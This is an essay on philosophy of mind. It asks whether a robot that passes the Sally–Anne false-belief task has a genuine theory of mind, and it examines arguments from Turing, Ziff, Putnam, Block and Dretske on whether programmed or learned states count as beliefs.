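# Programmed and learned mental states, and whether a robot can have a genuine theory of mind

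## What would it mean for a robot to have a genuine theory of mind?

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to others and to predict their behaviour from them. For example, a man who sees his neighbour patting her coat pocket at her front door supposes that she wants to get in and believes she has her key, so he expects her to try the other pocket next. Almost everyone past early childhood does this, mostly without noticing. Engineers have built robots that appear to do it too, and a few of those robots have taken tests that psychologists designed for children. Whether such a machine really has beliefs about what people believe depends partly on the machine and partly on what a belief is. It may also depend on where the capacity came from. Experience shapes some capacities, while evolution or an engineer fixes others in advance, and one might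 think that a machine whose maker supplied the answers has no beliefs of its own.

The term "theory of mind" comes from the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who were working with a chimpanzee. They defined having a theory of mind as attributing mental states to oneself and to other creatures (Premack and Woodruff, 1978). They called it a theory because mental states can't be observed directly and must be inferred, and because a system of such inferences yields predictions about what others will do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* calls the label a poor one because it seems to assume that people understand each other by applying something like a scientific theory. On a rival view, they use their own minds as a working model of the other person's. The label is still used, and it now covers the capacity however it works.

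Premack and Woodruff's chimpanzee, Sarah, watched four videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get bananas. In one tape the bananas hung out of reach overhead, and in another they lay beyond the bars. In a third, a box also stood in the way, and in the last, the box was weighed down with cement blocks. The trainer froze each tape near its end, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed the solution, and left the room so that he could not cue her. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on the problem with the cement blocks. Premack and Woodruff interpreted her choices as evidence that she believed the man wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They conceded that the experiment could not establish this by itself, because Sarah might have been completing a familiar sequence of events or picking what she would have done in his place.

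### Why the standard test involves a false belief

Three philosophers, Jonathan Bennett, Daniel Dennett and Gilbert Harman, published comments on the paper, and all three wanted better evidence. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) sets out the reasoning that Dennett and others offered. Suppose an animal knows there is chocolate in a basket and watches a second animal search for food. The first may expect the second to look in the basket simply because the chocolate is there. Its prediction would be right even though it had not thought about the other's mind. A correct prediction can show whether the first animal relied on the second's belief or on the facts only when that belief is false, because otherwise both lead to the same prediction.

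In *Three decades of False Belief Task*, Balmaceda (2016) recounts a test that Harman proposed. One chimpanzee watches another see a banana go into an opaque pot. Someone then distracts the second chimpanzee and moves the banana to a similar pot nearby. If the first chimpanzee expects the second to go to the original pot, it has some conception of belief. In *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, Bennett (1978) called for a similar test of what a chimpanzee takes a person to believe about the situation in front of them. For instance, the chimpanzee could see someone turn a key while that person is looking away.

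In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned these suggestions into an experiment for children about a boy called Maxi, whose mother moves his chocolate to another cupboard while he is out. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, simplified the story for use with autistic children. Their version, the Sally–Anne task, became the standard false-belief task, a test in which the right answer depends on a person's false belief rather than on the facts. The task runs as follows.

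1. The experimenter introduces two dolls, Sally and Anne, and checks that the child knows which is which.
2. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes away.
3. While she is gone, Anne takes the marble out of the basket and puts it in her own box.
4. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the belief question: where will Sally look for her marble?
5. The experimenter then asks where the marble really is, and where it was at the beginning.

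The correct answer to the belief question is the basket. A child who answers from her own knowledge of where the marble is points to the box. The last two questions help identify children who answer "basket" for the wrong reason. A child who missed the switch, for example, would also say "basket", but she would then be wrong about where the marble really is. Children generally begin to pass at about four.

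Bloom and German warn against treating this test as a measure of the whole capacity. A child can fail it for reasons that have little to do with understanding minds, because she also has to follow two characters through a story, remember two locations, and grasp that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should. Children also show some understanding of minds well before they pass. In an experiment by the psychologist Daniela O'Neill, which Bloom and German describe, two-year-olds saw a toy put on a high shelf and later asked a parent to fetch it. They were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards it if the parent had been absent and so couldn't know where it was.

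Bloom and German think success on the Sally–Anne task is informative, and say it would be "big news" if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee passed. But a robot, unlike a two-year-old, can be designed by an engineer who has already read the procedure. If the engineer gives it the rule that people look for a thing where they last put it, the robot will answer "basket". This is a behaviour rule, which links what can be observed of others directly to what they will do, without representing their mental states. To have a genuine theory of mind, a robot would need to have beliefs, and some of those beliefs would have to be about what others believe.

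### Three meanings of "programmed"

Someone who objects that a robot is "only programmed" could mean that engineers wrote its rules explicitly, that the robot's own experience had no influence on the capacity, or just that somebody made the robot. All three are usually true of a hand-coded robot, so people can easily shift from one meaning to another. In other cases, only some of them are true.

Some psychologists and philosophers, among them Simon Baron-Cohen, Jerry Fodor and Alan Leslie, have held that theory of mind in humans matures from an innate module, a specialised part of the mind that develops without learning (though the meaning of "innate" is disputed). If they are right, a child's ability to attribute beliefs is "programmed" in the sense that her own experience did not shape it, even though nobody designed her brain or wrote the rules it follows.

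A trained neural network is nearly the opposite. Engineers choose its structure and collect its training data, but they do not write the rules it ends up following. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, a little at a time in response to examples and feedback until the outputs are good enough. The engineers may be unable to say what rule the finished network applies.

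A verdict that rests on one of these meanings may not hold for another. Bennett, commenting on a different paper in the same journal issue, considered whether an aeroplane whose unseen guide answers radio messages sensibly has a conscious pilot on board. He wrote that a tremendously complex hard-wired device might manage the conversation, but that if it were "perfectly ineducable" it would not be conscious, however well it talked. He objects that the device cannot learn, not that it had a maker or that someone wrote its rules. Being unable to learn also differs from never having learned, since engineers can train a network and then freeze its weights. Such a machine would have a learned capacity but would still fail Bennett's standard, because it could not learn anything further.

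### A capacity and the beliefs it produces

A capacity, meaning a standing ability to form beliefs of some kind, is also different from the particular beliefs it produces. Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, notes that a person may attribute one belief to a robot now and a different one a minute later, whereas cognitive capacities develop and decay much more slowly.

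Leslie's account shows how an innate module can produce descriptions that are not innate. Leslie proposed an innate "theory-of-mind mechanism" that uses information about how people have behaved to produce descriptions of their mental states. Each description specifies an agent, the agent's attitude, the part of the world that the attitude concerns, and its content, which is what a mental state is about and what would make it true or false. In the Sally–Anne task, the output is roughly that Sally believes of her marble that it is in the basket. A child is not born with this description but forms it from information about what Sally has done.

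Suppose engineers program a robot to keep one record of where things are and a separate record for each person in the room. An explicit rule updates the main record whenever an object moves, but updates a person's record only if that person was in a position to see the move. The robot's camera picks up Sally putting a marble in a basket, and both the main record and Sally's record now read "basket". Sally leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The main record changes to "box", but Sally's still reads "basket". When asked where Sally will look for the marble, the robot consults her record and correctly answers "the basket".

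The engineers wrote the rule, but they did not write the entry "Sally: marble in basket". That came from what the camera picked up, and if Sally had used the box to begin with, the entry would have been different. So even if "programmed" is a fair description of the tracker's capacity in every sense of the word, it does not follow that someone programmed the particular state the robot is in when it answers. Whether that state deserves to be called a belief is a separate question. (If it is one, incidentally, it is a true belief about a false one. The marble is not in the basket, but Sally does think it is.)

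### As if, or really

People readily describe things without minds as if they had them. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of moving geometric shapes and asked what they saw. Almost everyone described the shapes as agents with motives and purposes, though presumably nobody believed the shapes really had any. Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) examined systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict in this way, by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. His definition left open whether such systems really have beliefs and desires.

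Thellman and Ziemke, whose work on human–robot interaction Datteri quotes, concluded that people tend to explain and predict what robots do by reference to mental states "without reflecting on the reality of those states". They also knew of no evidence that people's views on whether those states are real affect how well they predict the robot's behaviour. Datteri is less sure that attributing mental states can be separated from taking a view on their reality, since on his analysis attributing a belief to a robot already involves some commitment about what the robot is like. He also observes that few experiments have directly asked people whether they think a robot's mind is real. Researchers more often analyse what participants say or have them choose statements from a list. Someone who ticks "The robot believes that this is an apple" might mean it literally, or might be speaking as they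 would about a cartoon character.

A mental state is genuine if the system really has it, and merely "as-if" when observers ascribe it because doing so is convenient. How readily people attribute beliefs to a robot, for example by ticking a box on a questionnaire, is evidence about those people and cannot settle whether the robot's beliefs are genuine or as-if.

### Four robots

Four hypothetical robots behave exactly alike. Each watches the Sally–Anne scene through a camera, answers "basket" to the belief question, and gets the other two questions right.

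Engineers wrote every rule the first robot follows. The second contains a neural network that engineers trained on thousands of scenes, correcting it until it stopped making mistakes. The third is a copy of the second. A technician built an identical body and loaded the trained weights, so it answers correctly the first time it is switched on, though it has never seen a training scene. The fourth has no maker. By sheer coincidence, a storm in a scrapyard threw together parts that match the second robot piece for piece.

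| Robot | Did someone write its rules? | Did its own experience shape the capacity? | Did someone make it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trained | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copied | No | No, only the original's did | Yes |
| Assembled by chance | No | No | No |

Philosophers' theories of belief conflict over which of the four robots has beliefs about Sally. On one theory, having beliefs is just being a system whose behaviour others can reliably predict by ascribing beliefs to it. The robots behave alike, so either all four have beliefs about Sally or none does. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, which is how it links sensory input to other mental states and to behaviour. The trained robot, its copy and the scrapyard robot are identical inside, so functionalists must give the same answer for all three. Their answer for the hand-coded robot depends on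 how its rules are organised.

Other theories take history into account. According to some of them, a state's content depends on its function (what it is there to do), which comes from the selection, learning or design that explains why it exists. No such process explains the scrapyard robot, so on these theories it would have no beliefs about Sally, even though its parts are indistinguishable from those of the trained robot, which might have them. Theorists who require the individual to do its own learning would also exclude the hand-coded robot, and would have to decide whether the copy qualifies.

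A more sceptical position relies on the distinction between original intentionality, the content a state has in its own right, and derived intentionality, the content it has only because someone uses or interprets it that way. The words in a diary are about last Tuesday because the writer and her readers take them to be. If a machine's states are like that, the first three robots have at most derived representations of what Sally thinks, and the scrapyard robot does not have even those until somebody starts to use it.

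## Does being programmed by someone else rule out having a mind?

The complaint that a machine does only what its programmer tells it to is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Alan Turing took this up in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) as an objection to the idea that machines could think.

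Turing considered two readings of the objection. The first is that a machine never does anything really new. He answered that the same doubt arises about people, since nobody can be certain that his own original work did not grow from what his teachers taught him. The second is that a machine can never take us by surprise, which Turing thought was false. Machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He suspected that people miss this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. That assumption is wrong, since a programmer can write every rule of a chess program and still lose to it.

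Turing's reply that machines can surprise us removes one reason for giving the programmer credit for everything the machine does. But it gives no reason to think the machine has thoughts, because a pair of dice can surprise us too.

Turing also proposed that engineers write a program that simulates a child's mind, which would be simpler than one that simulates an adult's, and then educate it. He compared the initial program to what a child inherits. The education would include rewards and punishments, which would make the machine more likely to repeat whatever had led to a reward. He expected the teacher to often know very little about what was going on inside the pupil. Lovelace's "orders" would then account for the machine's starting point but much less of what it later became.

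The philosopher Mortimer Adler thought being programmed by someone else made a difference in kind. In *The Challenge to the Computer*, Adler (2008) set aside the completely programmed computer because it "does only what it is programmed to do". He reserved the word "robot" for a machine that has at most some "infant programming" and learns the rest. He thought one mark of such a machine is that it can make errors that mechanical defects do not fully explain.

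But a hand-coded machine can make errors like that too. Suppose Sally watches through the keyhole, out of the camera's view, while Anne moves the marble. The hand-coded robot that keeps a separate record for each person in the room will wrongly predict that Sally will look in the basket, even though every part of the robot is working properly.

### Ziff on programming and on life

Paul Ziff's "The Feelings of Robots" (1959) argues that robots could not have feelings however well they acted. Long (2010), in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, quotes it at length and defends its conclusion. One of Ziff's chief arguments is that a robot is programmed, so what it does "will depend on the whim of the man who makes it". Long explains that an engineer could make a robot that acts tired after lifting a feather, or cries out as if in pain at a gentle caress, and nobody would take that behaviour as a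 sign of tiredness or pain. A robot that groans after carrying a heavy load is no different, because its maker has only chosen a more plausible moment for the groan. Ziff concluded that there are no psychological truths about robots, only about the people who make them.

This is a good argument about evidence, because someone who knows that the engineer could have attached the groan to anything shouldn't treat it as proof of fatigue. The argument is less persuasive about belief. If an engineer wired a robot to say "basket" whenever Sally appears, the answer would reveal nothing about what the robot represents. But the answer of the robot with separate records depends on what Sally was able to see, so it is evidence of an internal state that varies with Sally's situation, no matter who wrote the rule.

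Ziff's second argument does not depend on programming. He held that only living creatures can literally have feelings, and that robots are mechanisms and therefore not alive. On his view, saying that a robot feels tired is a misuse of words rather than a hypothesis. He also allowed that robots may calculate but denied that they literally reason. Okamoto (2018), in *“The Feeling of Robots” debate*, points out that Ziff's case does not rest on any specific premise about technology, so better robots would not refute it. J. J. C. Smart disputed Ziff's thesis in *Professor Ziff on robots*, a two-page reply that the journal *Analysis* published three months after Ziff's paper.

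Long supports the claim about life by arguing that behaviour expresses a mental state only against a background of the creature's own needs and interests. We see a trapped fly as trying to get free because we know that flies need to move about, find food and avoid threats. A battery-powered beetle could make much the same movements, but once we know what it is, we stop seeing them as attempts to do anything. Similarly, a Mars probe can search for features of the planet that interest its makers, but not for features that interest the probe.

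Long's main opponent is the philosopher William Lycan, who imagines an android called Harry whose behaviour is indistinguishable from a talented human adult's. Lycan grants that engineers gave Harry his purposes, but asks why their origin should matter once Harry has them. Harry also learns, and physical defects and random elements give him quirks, so people who knew only his original program could hardly predict his behaviour. Long replies that a machine that departs from its program has become less reliable but has not acquired any concerns of its own.

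Lycan's next example is Hubert, a molecular duplicate of an existing person that scientists make by synthesising billions of human cells and joining them together. Long accepts that Hubert would have a mind, provided that the cells formed a growing and functioning organism, even if people had designed him by genetic manipulation. In that case, Hubert's designers would have chosen his needs, just as Harry's engineers chose Harry's. If Hubert's needs are still his own, then having a designer is not enough to stop Harry's needs from being his own. Long must therefore rely entirely on the fact that Harry is not alive, and he has to explain why a need for food can belong to the thing that has it but a need for electricity cannot. He writes that a robot's smooth running is "our concern, not its concern", but that is the point in dispute.

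Lycan also describes Henrietta, a woman whose surgeons replace her diseased neurons with microchips a few at a time, and then much of the rest of her. She goes on talking and writing poetry as before. Long concedes that she might keep her mental states with an artificial brain in a living body, because the body would still have needs. But he thinks that once nothing organic remained, the replica would be repeating outdated information about the motives of a woman who no longer existed.

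That is more plausible for her hunger than for her belief about where she left her keys. Still, Long has a reason for thinking that life matters to thought as well as to feeling, which he takes from the philosopher Jay Rosenberg. Rosenberg discussed ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words and building replies around them. He held that a real therapist says things for a purpose, but ELIZA had no purposes and could not care about anything, so its replies did not show intelligence. He thought that future machines might have purposes, however, and accused those who limit personhood to rational animals of "protoplasmic chauvinism".

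### Putnam's answers

Hilary Putnam examined the programming objection more closely than anyone else in this debate. In *Robots* (1964), he asks whether a robot could be conscious, using "conscious" as shorthand for having feelings, thoughts and attitudes. His robot, Oscar, is "psychologically isomorphic" to a human being, meaning that the same psychological states and laws give the simplest and most revealing account of how both behave. This condition is stronger than similar behaviour because it covers how Oscar would behave in all possible circumstances and requires that the same kinds of internal state explain what he does.

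Putnam uses the name "phonograph-record argument" for the claim that a robot "plays" behaviour only as a record plays music, so that when we laugh at a robot's joke, we are really enjoying the programmer's wit. He agrees that this would be true of a robot whose brain was a library of routines that the programmer had imagined in full detail. Such a robot could not learn anything the programmer did not already know, so it would not be isomorphic to a human. But he also imagines a robot that is as helpless at "birth" as a baby and acquires our culture by growing up among us. If this robot later makes up a joke, the programmer invented the system that produced the joke, but not the joke itself.

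According to the reprogramming argument, a robot has no real character of its own because someone could at any time reprogram it to behave in the opposite way, whereas a human changed like this, with a fixed new set of responses, would be a monster and no longer fully human. Putnam replies that this assumes programmed behaviour must be wholly predictable. If a surgeon operates on a criminal's brain and turns him into a good citizen who can still learn, change and perhaps become a criminal again, the surgeon has not created a monster. And if the robot Oscar is isomorphic to a human, people can reprogram Oscar exactly as far as they can reprogram a human.

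That last step depends on Oscar being so much like us. Engineers can overwrite an ordinary robot's software in seconds, and nobody can do anything like that to a person. But how easily someone could change a state is little evidence of whether it exists now. We can't conclude that a robot has no belief about Sally today just because a technician is going to erase its record of her tomorrow.

Putnam also replies more generally that both arguments rely on robots being artefacts and deterministic systems whose behaviour a designer has selected in advance. He calls it "purely contingent" that these things are not true of humans. We might one day discover that superintelligent creators had made us and anticipated our every utterance. If the arguments were sound, that discovery would mean we are not conscious. The arguments would also fail to show that all robots lack consciousness, since not every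 imaginable robot has had its behaviour selected in advance.

A creator could have "anticipated" what a woman said to her neighbour this morning merely by foreseeing it, and she would still have done her own thinking. But if the creator had written out each of her sentences beforehand and stored them in her head, to come out at the right moment, it would be much less obvious that she was thinking at all. Putnam's general reply is convincing about design and foresight, but it doesn't settle the case of the stored sentences.

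Putnam used a similar comparison against an argument Ziff had made to him in conversation. Ziff had said that if something in the garden looked and grew like a flower but contained gears and vacuum tubes, we would call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. On this view, structure determines whether a thing is alive, and only living things can be conscious. Putnam imagines two androids with the same psychology and the same amount of programming, one made of soft, protoplasm-like material and the other of hardware. Ziff would have to say that the meaning of "alive" may make the first conscious and the second a mere machine. Putnam found that quite contrary to his sense of the language. He thought that behaviour, and how a thing's psychology organises it, should count for much more with something like a person than with a plant.

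Putnam thinks the arguments that Oscar has a mind are no better than the arguments against it. He imagines that robots build their own robots, which he writes as ROBOTS, and that a robot philosopher who knows the full physical and psychological description of a ROBOT wonders whether ROBOTS have sensations. Putnam sees no reason to think there is a further property for the philosopher to discover, and he thinks we are in the same position with robots. Whether Oscar is conscious therefore "calls for a decision and not for a discovery", a decision about whether to treat robots as fellow members of our linguistic community. He would rather decide in their favour, because excluding them for having hard parts seems to him as silly as treating people differently because of their skin colour. Rogers Albritton, who commented on the paper, thought Putnam was "too ready to give robots the vote".

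If Putnam is right, there is no fact about whether Oscar's mental states are genuine or as-if until people decide. Many philosophers would find this hard to accept. But they can reject it and still accept his replies to the programming objection, because those replies show only that having a designer does not rule out having a mind.

### What about a robot that cannot learn?

Putnam answers the phonograph-record argument by describing a robot that learns. The hand-coded robot that watches Sally and Anne updates its records but never its rules, so it doesn't learn, at least if learning means acquiring new abilities. Putnam's answer may therefore seem to defend Oscar but not the hand-coded robot.

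The library robot that Putnam dismisses has two shortcomings, though. It can't learn, and, like a record, it can only play back routines that its programmer imagined in full. The hand-coded robot has only the first shortcoming. Its engineers wrote a rule about who was in a position to see an object move. Even if they never thought of marbles, or of a scene in which Anne moves one marble while Sally is out and another after she has come back, the robot will work out an answer to that scene. As Turing pointed out, people who know the rules do not automatically know what follows from them.

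Putnam's general reply also covers the hand-coded robot, since learning plays no part in it. If having a designer would not deprive humans of their minds, it does not by itself deprive this robot of one. The robot does lack the likeness to humans that makes Oscar such a strong candidate. Someone who denies that it has a mind can still appeal to its inability to learn, as Bennett did with his "perfectly ineducable" device, or to the lack of any learning in its past, as Fred Dretske did. Both objections would apply equally to a machine that nobody had programmed.

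### Block's machine

Putnam mentions the library robot only to set it aside, but Ned Block designed one in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people. The view comes from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block's machine would give sensible replies for an hour.

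1. Programmers consider every series of sentences that a typist could type in an hour. There are a great many of these, but the number is finite.
2. They pick out the ones that make up a conversation in which the second speaker's replies are sensible, and record them all on tape. To keep the replies convincing, they might write them as Block's Aunt Bertha would.
3. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random, and types the second sentence of it.
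4. The judge types another sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one, and types the fourth. It goes on like this until the hour is up.

The machine could reply sensibly to anything, yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

Nobody could build Block's machine, at least not in this form. Block takes an estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation takes about a hundred sentences, there are (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible series, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block doesn't think this matters, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a single possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim.

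He also argues that the method would work for a whole robot, because one could divide sights and sounds into a finite number of patterns without affecting behaviour. Such a robot could pass the Sally–Anne task by matching everything its camera had recorded to a stored sequence and giving the answer stored with it, "basket". It would never work out where the marble was or what Sally had seen.

One natural reason to deny that this robot has beliefs about Sally is that its programmers did all the thinking. Some of Block's remarks suggest this view. He says that all the intelligence the machine exhibits is that of its programmers, and that if it makes a clever pun, we should admire the programmer who thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that even brilliant games do not show that the man himself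 is brilliant.

But Block denies that the same is true of every machine that intelligent people design. If engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, he writes, then "the intelligence it exhibits is its own", just as ours is our own even if our parents worked hard to produce it. He adds in a footnote that the machine with the tapes would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because its information processing would still be "of the most elementary sort".

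Suppose instead that the machine had no programmers and had filled its own tapes by listening to an immense number of conversations and recording the sensible ones. Its store would then come from its own experience, but it would still answer the judge by finding a match and reading out the next line. If Block is right about the original machine, this one is no more intelligent. The fault is in how the machine produces its answers, so whether it had a programmer makes no difference, and it is hard to see how a history of recording could help.

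Daniel Dennett objected that intelligence should require a way to avoid the explosive growth in possibilities that makes Block's machine so enormous. Block answered that this concedes his main point, since it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside a system. He writes that his machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, which perhaps involves applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but that he wishes he could say more.

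The hand-coded robot with separate records does better than Block's machine because it derives its answer from a rule and from what it has seen. It is less clear whether it does well enough, since it has only one rule about who saw what and may know nothing else about people. If it falls short for that reason, engineers could improve it by writing more and better rules, and Block's argument does not imply that they would have to train it instead.

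### Having a belief and owning it

People who say that a robot is "only programmed" may mean that its mental states are not really its own, rather than that it has none. Philosophers of free will have examined this idea closely. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele imagines two philosophers in the same department. Ann works extremely hard because she values philosophy above almost everything, and she came to her values in the ordinary way. Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful reflection she values many other things more. Their dean wants Beth to be as productive as Ann, so he has brainwashers secretly implant Ann's values in Beth while she sleeps. Beth wakes up eager to work, thinks over her new priorities and endorses them.

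Mele holds that Ann is autonomous with respect to these values and that Beth is not, although both now care about the same things in the same way. Other philosophers disagree. Harry Frankfurt held that it does not matter how people came to have their desires so long as they identify with them. But both sides assume that Beth has the values. She wants to spend the day on philosophy, and anyone predicting or explaining her actions would have to know this. Mele objects that someone gave her the values by bypassing her own powers of judgement, and this objection would not apply if the brainwashing had failed.

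So even if a robot's states were not its own in Mele's sense, it would not follow that it didn't have them. There is also a reason to doubt that robots are usually in Beth's position. Beth already had values and a capacity to revise them, and the brainwashers overrode both. When engineers write a robot's first program, there is nothing there yet for them to override. They are in a position closer to that of whatever gave a newborn child its inborn tendencies, and we do not normally say that those tendencies belong to someone else. (Whether the *meaning* of the robot's states might still be borrowed from its makers is another matter.)

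The hand-coded robot's record of what Sally thinks normally comes from its camera, not its engineers. An engineer could type "Sally: marble in basket" directly into the robot's memory while the camera was off. That would be much more like what happened to Beth, or like a hypnotist convincing a man that there is a marble in a basket he has never looked into. The man has no good reason for his belief, and he might resent the hypnotist if he found out, but he does believe it. If he wanted a marble, he would look in the basket.

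## Must a state be learned to count as a belief?

According to Fred Dretske, an internal state is a belief only if the system has learned to act on it. If he is right, the hand-coded robot has no beliefs about Sally, however sensible its answers are. This is the main argument that the nature of a mental state depends on whether the capacity behind it was programmed or learned.

Dretske wanted to know what goes into a belief. In his essay *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*, which Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III* quotes at length, he writes that understanding thought requires a recipe for making a thought from simpler parts. None of those parts can already be a thought, just as a recipe for cake can't include a cake as an ingredient.

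Dretske bases his account of belief on a kind of correlation that he calls indication. As Ludwig (1993) defines it in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, a state indicates a fact if, given that state and certain fixed background conditions, the probability of the fact is one. Indication falls short of belief because it can't be mistaken. If there is no fire, nothing indicates that there is one, but people can still believe that there is. Dretske proposes that a state can be false once it has the function of indicating something, and that it gets this function through learning.

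### The bird and the red pellets

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) sets out three conditions that a system must meet for a type of output to count as action on Dretske's theory. Dretske defines action as behaviour controlled by thought.

1. The system has internal states of some type that correlate with a feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in a state of that type.
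3. It learns this partly because those states correlate with that feature.

Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system goes into a particular state, R, when a red pellet is in view, so the first condition holds. The bird pecks at all sorts of things as it explores, and because the red pellets taste good, a connection forms between R and pecking. Eventually the bird reliably pecks when it is in R, which meets the second condition. The third holds because R's correlation with red pellets helped to form the connection. If R had occurred at random, pecking while in R would have produced no more pellets than pecking at any other time, and the bird would not have learned the habit.

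For Dretske, R now represents the presence of red pellets, and when the bird is in R, it believes there is a red pellet in front of it. If someone drops a red bead and the bird goes into R and pecks at the bead, the bird has a false belief.

The philosopher Stephen Stich describes a similar case, in which a rat can get food by pressing a bar, but only while a light is on. The rat already has a perceptual state that indicates the light is on, but before training this state isn't connected to pressing the bar. Conditioning links the two, and Stich writes that for Dretske the state is then "a belief, or at least a proto-belief". Ludwig explains that Dretske identifies a basic desire for food, for example, with the animal's tendency to form such links when a movement brings food.

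### What triggers a movement and what set up the connection

Once the rat is trained, the light makes it press the bar, and it isn't obvious why we should care how the link got there. Dretske's answer distinguishes two kinds of cause, which Ludwig illustrates with a thermostat. When the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit, the thermostat turns on the heater. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, but it doesn't explain why the thermostat turns on the heater and not the washing machine. That happens because somebody wired the thermostat to the heater, which is the structuring cause. Dretske's later paper *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* applies the same distinction to a computer. Moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

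Dretske needed the distinction because the content of a belief can seem to have no effect on behaviour. A vending machine responds to the size and shape of a coin, and the coin's value has no effect on it. Similarly, nerve signals seem to be enough to move an arm, whatever those signals are about. Dretske replied that physiology and content explain different things. Nerve signals explain why the bird's head moved just now. Signals of that kind make this bird peck, rather than fly off or do nothing, because they accompanied red pellets in the bird's past. So in an animal that has learned, he thought, what a state is about helps to explain what the animal does. A thermostat's internal state has the effect it does because an electrician wired it that way.

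### Thermostats, flowers and instincts

A thermostat meets the first condition, since it has an internal state that correlates with low temperatures, but it fails the second because it never learned to turn on the heater. Dretske also discussed the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Something inside the plant must correlate with the season and help to cause the change, but no individual plant learned this response, so the plant does not believe that summer has come.

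Whether every plant fails the test is an empirical question. In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported that pea plants, trained for three days in Y-shaped mazes with fans and lights, had learned by association. If so, then on Dretske's theory peas would be candidates for having beliefs. But *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* (Markel 2020) casts doubt on the result.

Dretske's theory also implies that instinctive states aren't beliefs, which is harder to accept. Suppose a fledgling crouches the first time it sees a hawk. It has an internal state that correlates with hawks and responds sensibly when in that state, but it never learned to do so. On this theory, it doesn't yet believe that there is a hawk overhead. Salay, in *An Unconventional Look at AI*, similarly distinguishes adaptability from intelligence. Cockroaches switch to other foods when their usual ones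 run short, but this response is "canned" for the individual cockroach and new only from the perspective of the species. For Salay, an intelligent response is one that an individual develops to a situation it has met in its own life. On this view, a household robot that freezes when it meets an unfamiliar task isn't intelligent either.

Human theory of mind may be partly instinctive as well. If it matures from an innate module, as Alan Leslie held, a child doesn't learn to keep track of what Sally thinks. Dretske could still reply that the child has learned to use this information, for instance to answer questions or find a good hiding place. But on his theory, an infant who looked towards the basket without having learned to would not be acting on a belief about Sally.

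Dretske applied the theory to machines in *Can intelligence be artificial?* (1993). Butlin reports that he concluded that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because genuine intelligence must be learned and nothing artificial can be learned. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had mentioned learning in connectionist systems (neural networks) in his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988). One way to make sense of the conclusion is to take "artificial" to describe intelligence that someone builds in ready-made. A network with artificial circuits could then be intelligent if it had learned, but its intelligence would not count as artificial.

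### Dennett's objection

Daniel Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning must establish the connection when evolution or design could. The bird pecks when it is in state R because R correlated with red pellets. The fledgling crouches because a similar state in its ancestors correlated with hawks, and the ones that crouched left more offspring. The thermostat's makers connected a strip of metal to the switch because the strip bends as it cools. In all three cases, the correlation partly explains why the connection exists.

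The quickest argument for requiring learning is that thermostats and scarlet gilias would otherwise count as agents. Butlin calls this argument simple but unsatisfying. It shows that the theory needs some further condition, but a condition about complexity or flexibility might exclude thermostats just as well.

Dretske had a better reply about evolution, based on an observation by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Suppose a school admits only children who can already read. The policy explains why everyone in the classroom can read, but it doesn't explain why Tom can, because his grandmother taught him. Likewise, natural selection explains why the population is full of birds that crouch at hawks, but not why this particular fledgling does, which is because of how its genes built its brain. Learning, by contrast, does explain why an individual bird pecks at red pellets.

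But the reply doesn't cover design, because the electrician wired this particular thermostat. A defender of Dretske can respond that the electrician wired it as he did because he *believed* that the strip bends in the cold, and he would have done the same if he had been wrong. The correlation therefore leads to the connection only through someone else's belief. Dretske's recipe for thought excludes other people's attitudes as ingredients, since using them would be like making candy out of candy.

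This is a fair point about an electrician who wires the thermostat and never comes back, but most engineers test what they build. If the strip hadn't bent in the cold, the owner would have complained and the electrician would have changed the wiring. So the correlation does help to explain why the wiring is still there. The second robot's training also depended on people's beliefs about where Sally would look, because someone had to use them to provide the right answers for thousands of scenes. If other people's beliefs rule out the hand-coded robot, it's hard to see why they don't rule out the trained one.

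Butlin offers another justification, taken from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. An agent should be autonomous, meaning partly independent of what its designers knew or, more generally, of the information that evolution or design put into its initial form. Butlin says the learning requirement needs more justification than this, but he grants it to examine another part of the theory. Independence is useful in a robot because designers are sometimes wrong, but it is less clear why a state that comes entirely from a designer's knowledge should not count as a belief, even a second-hand one.

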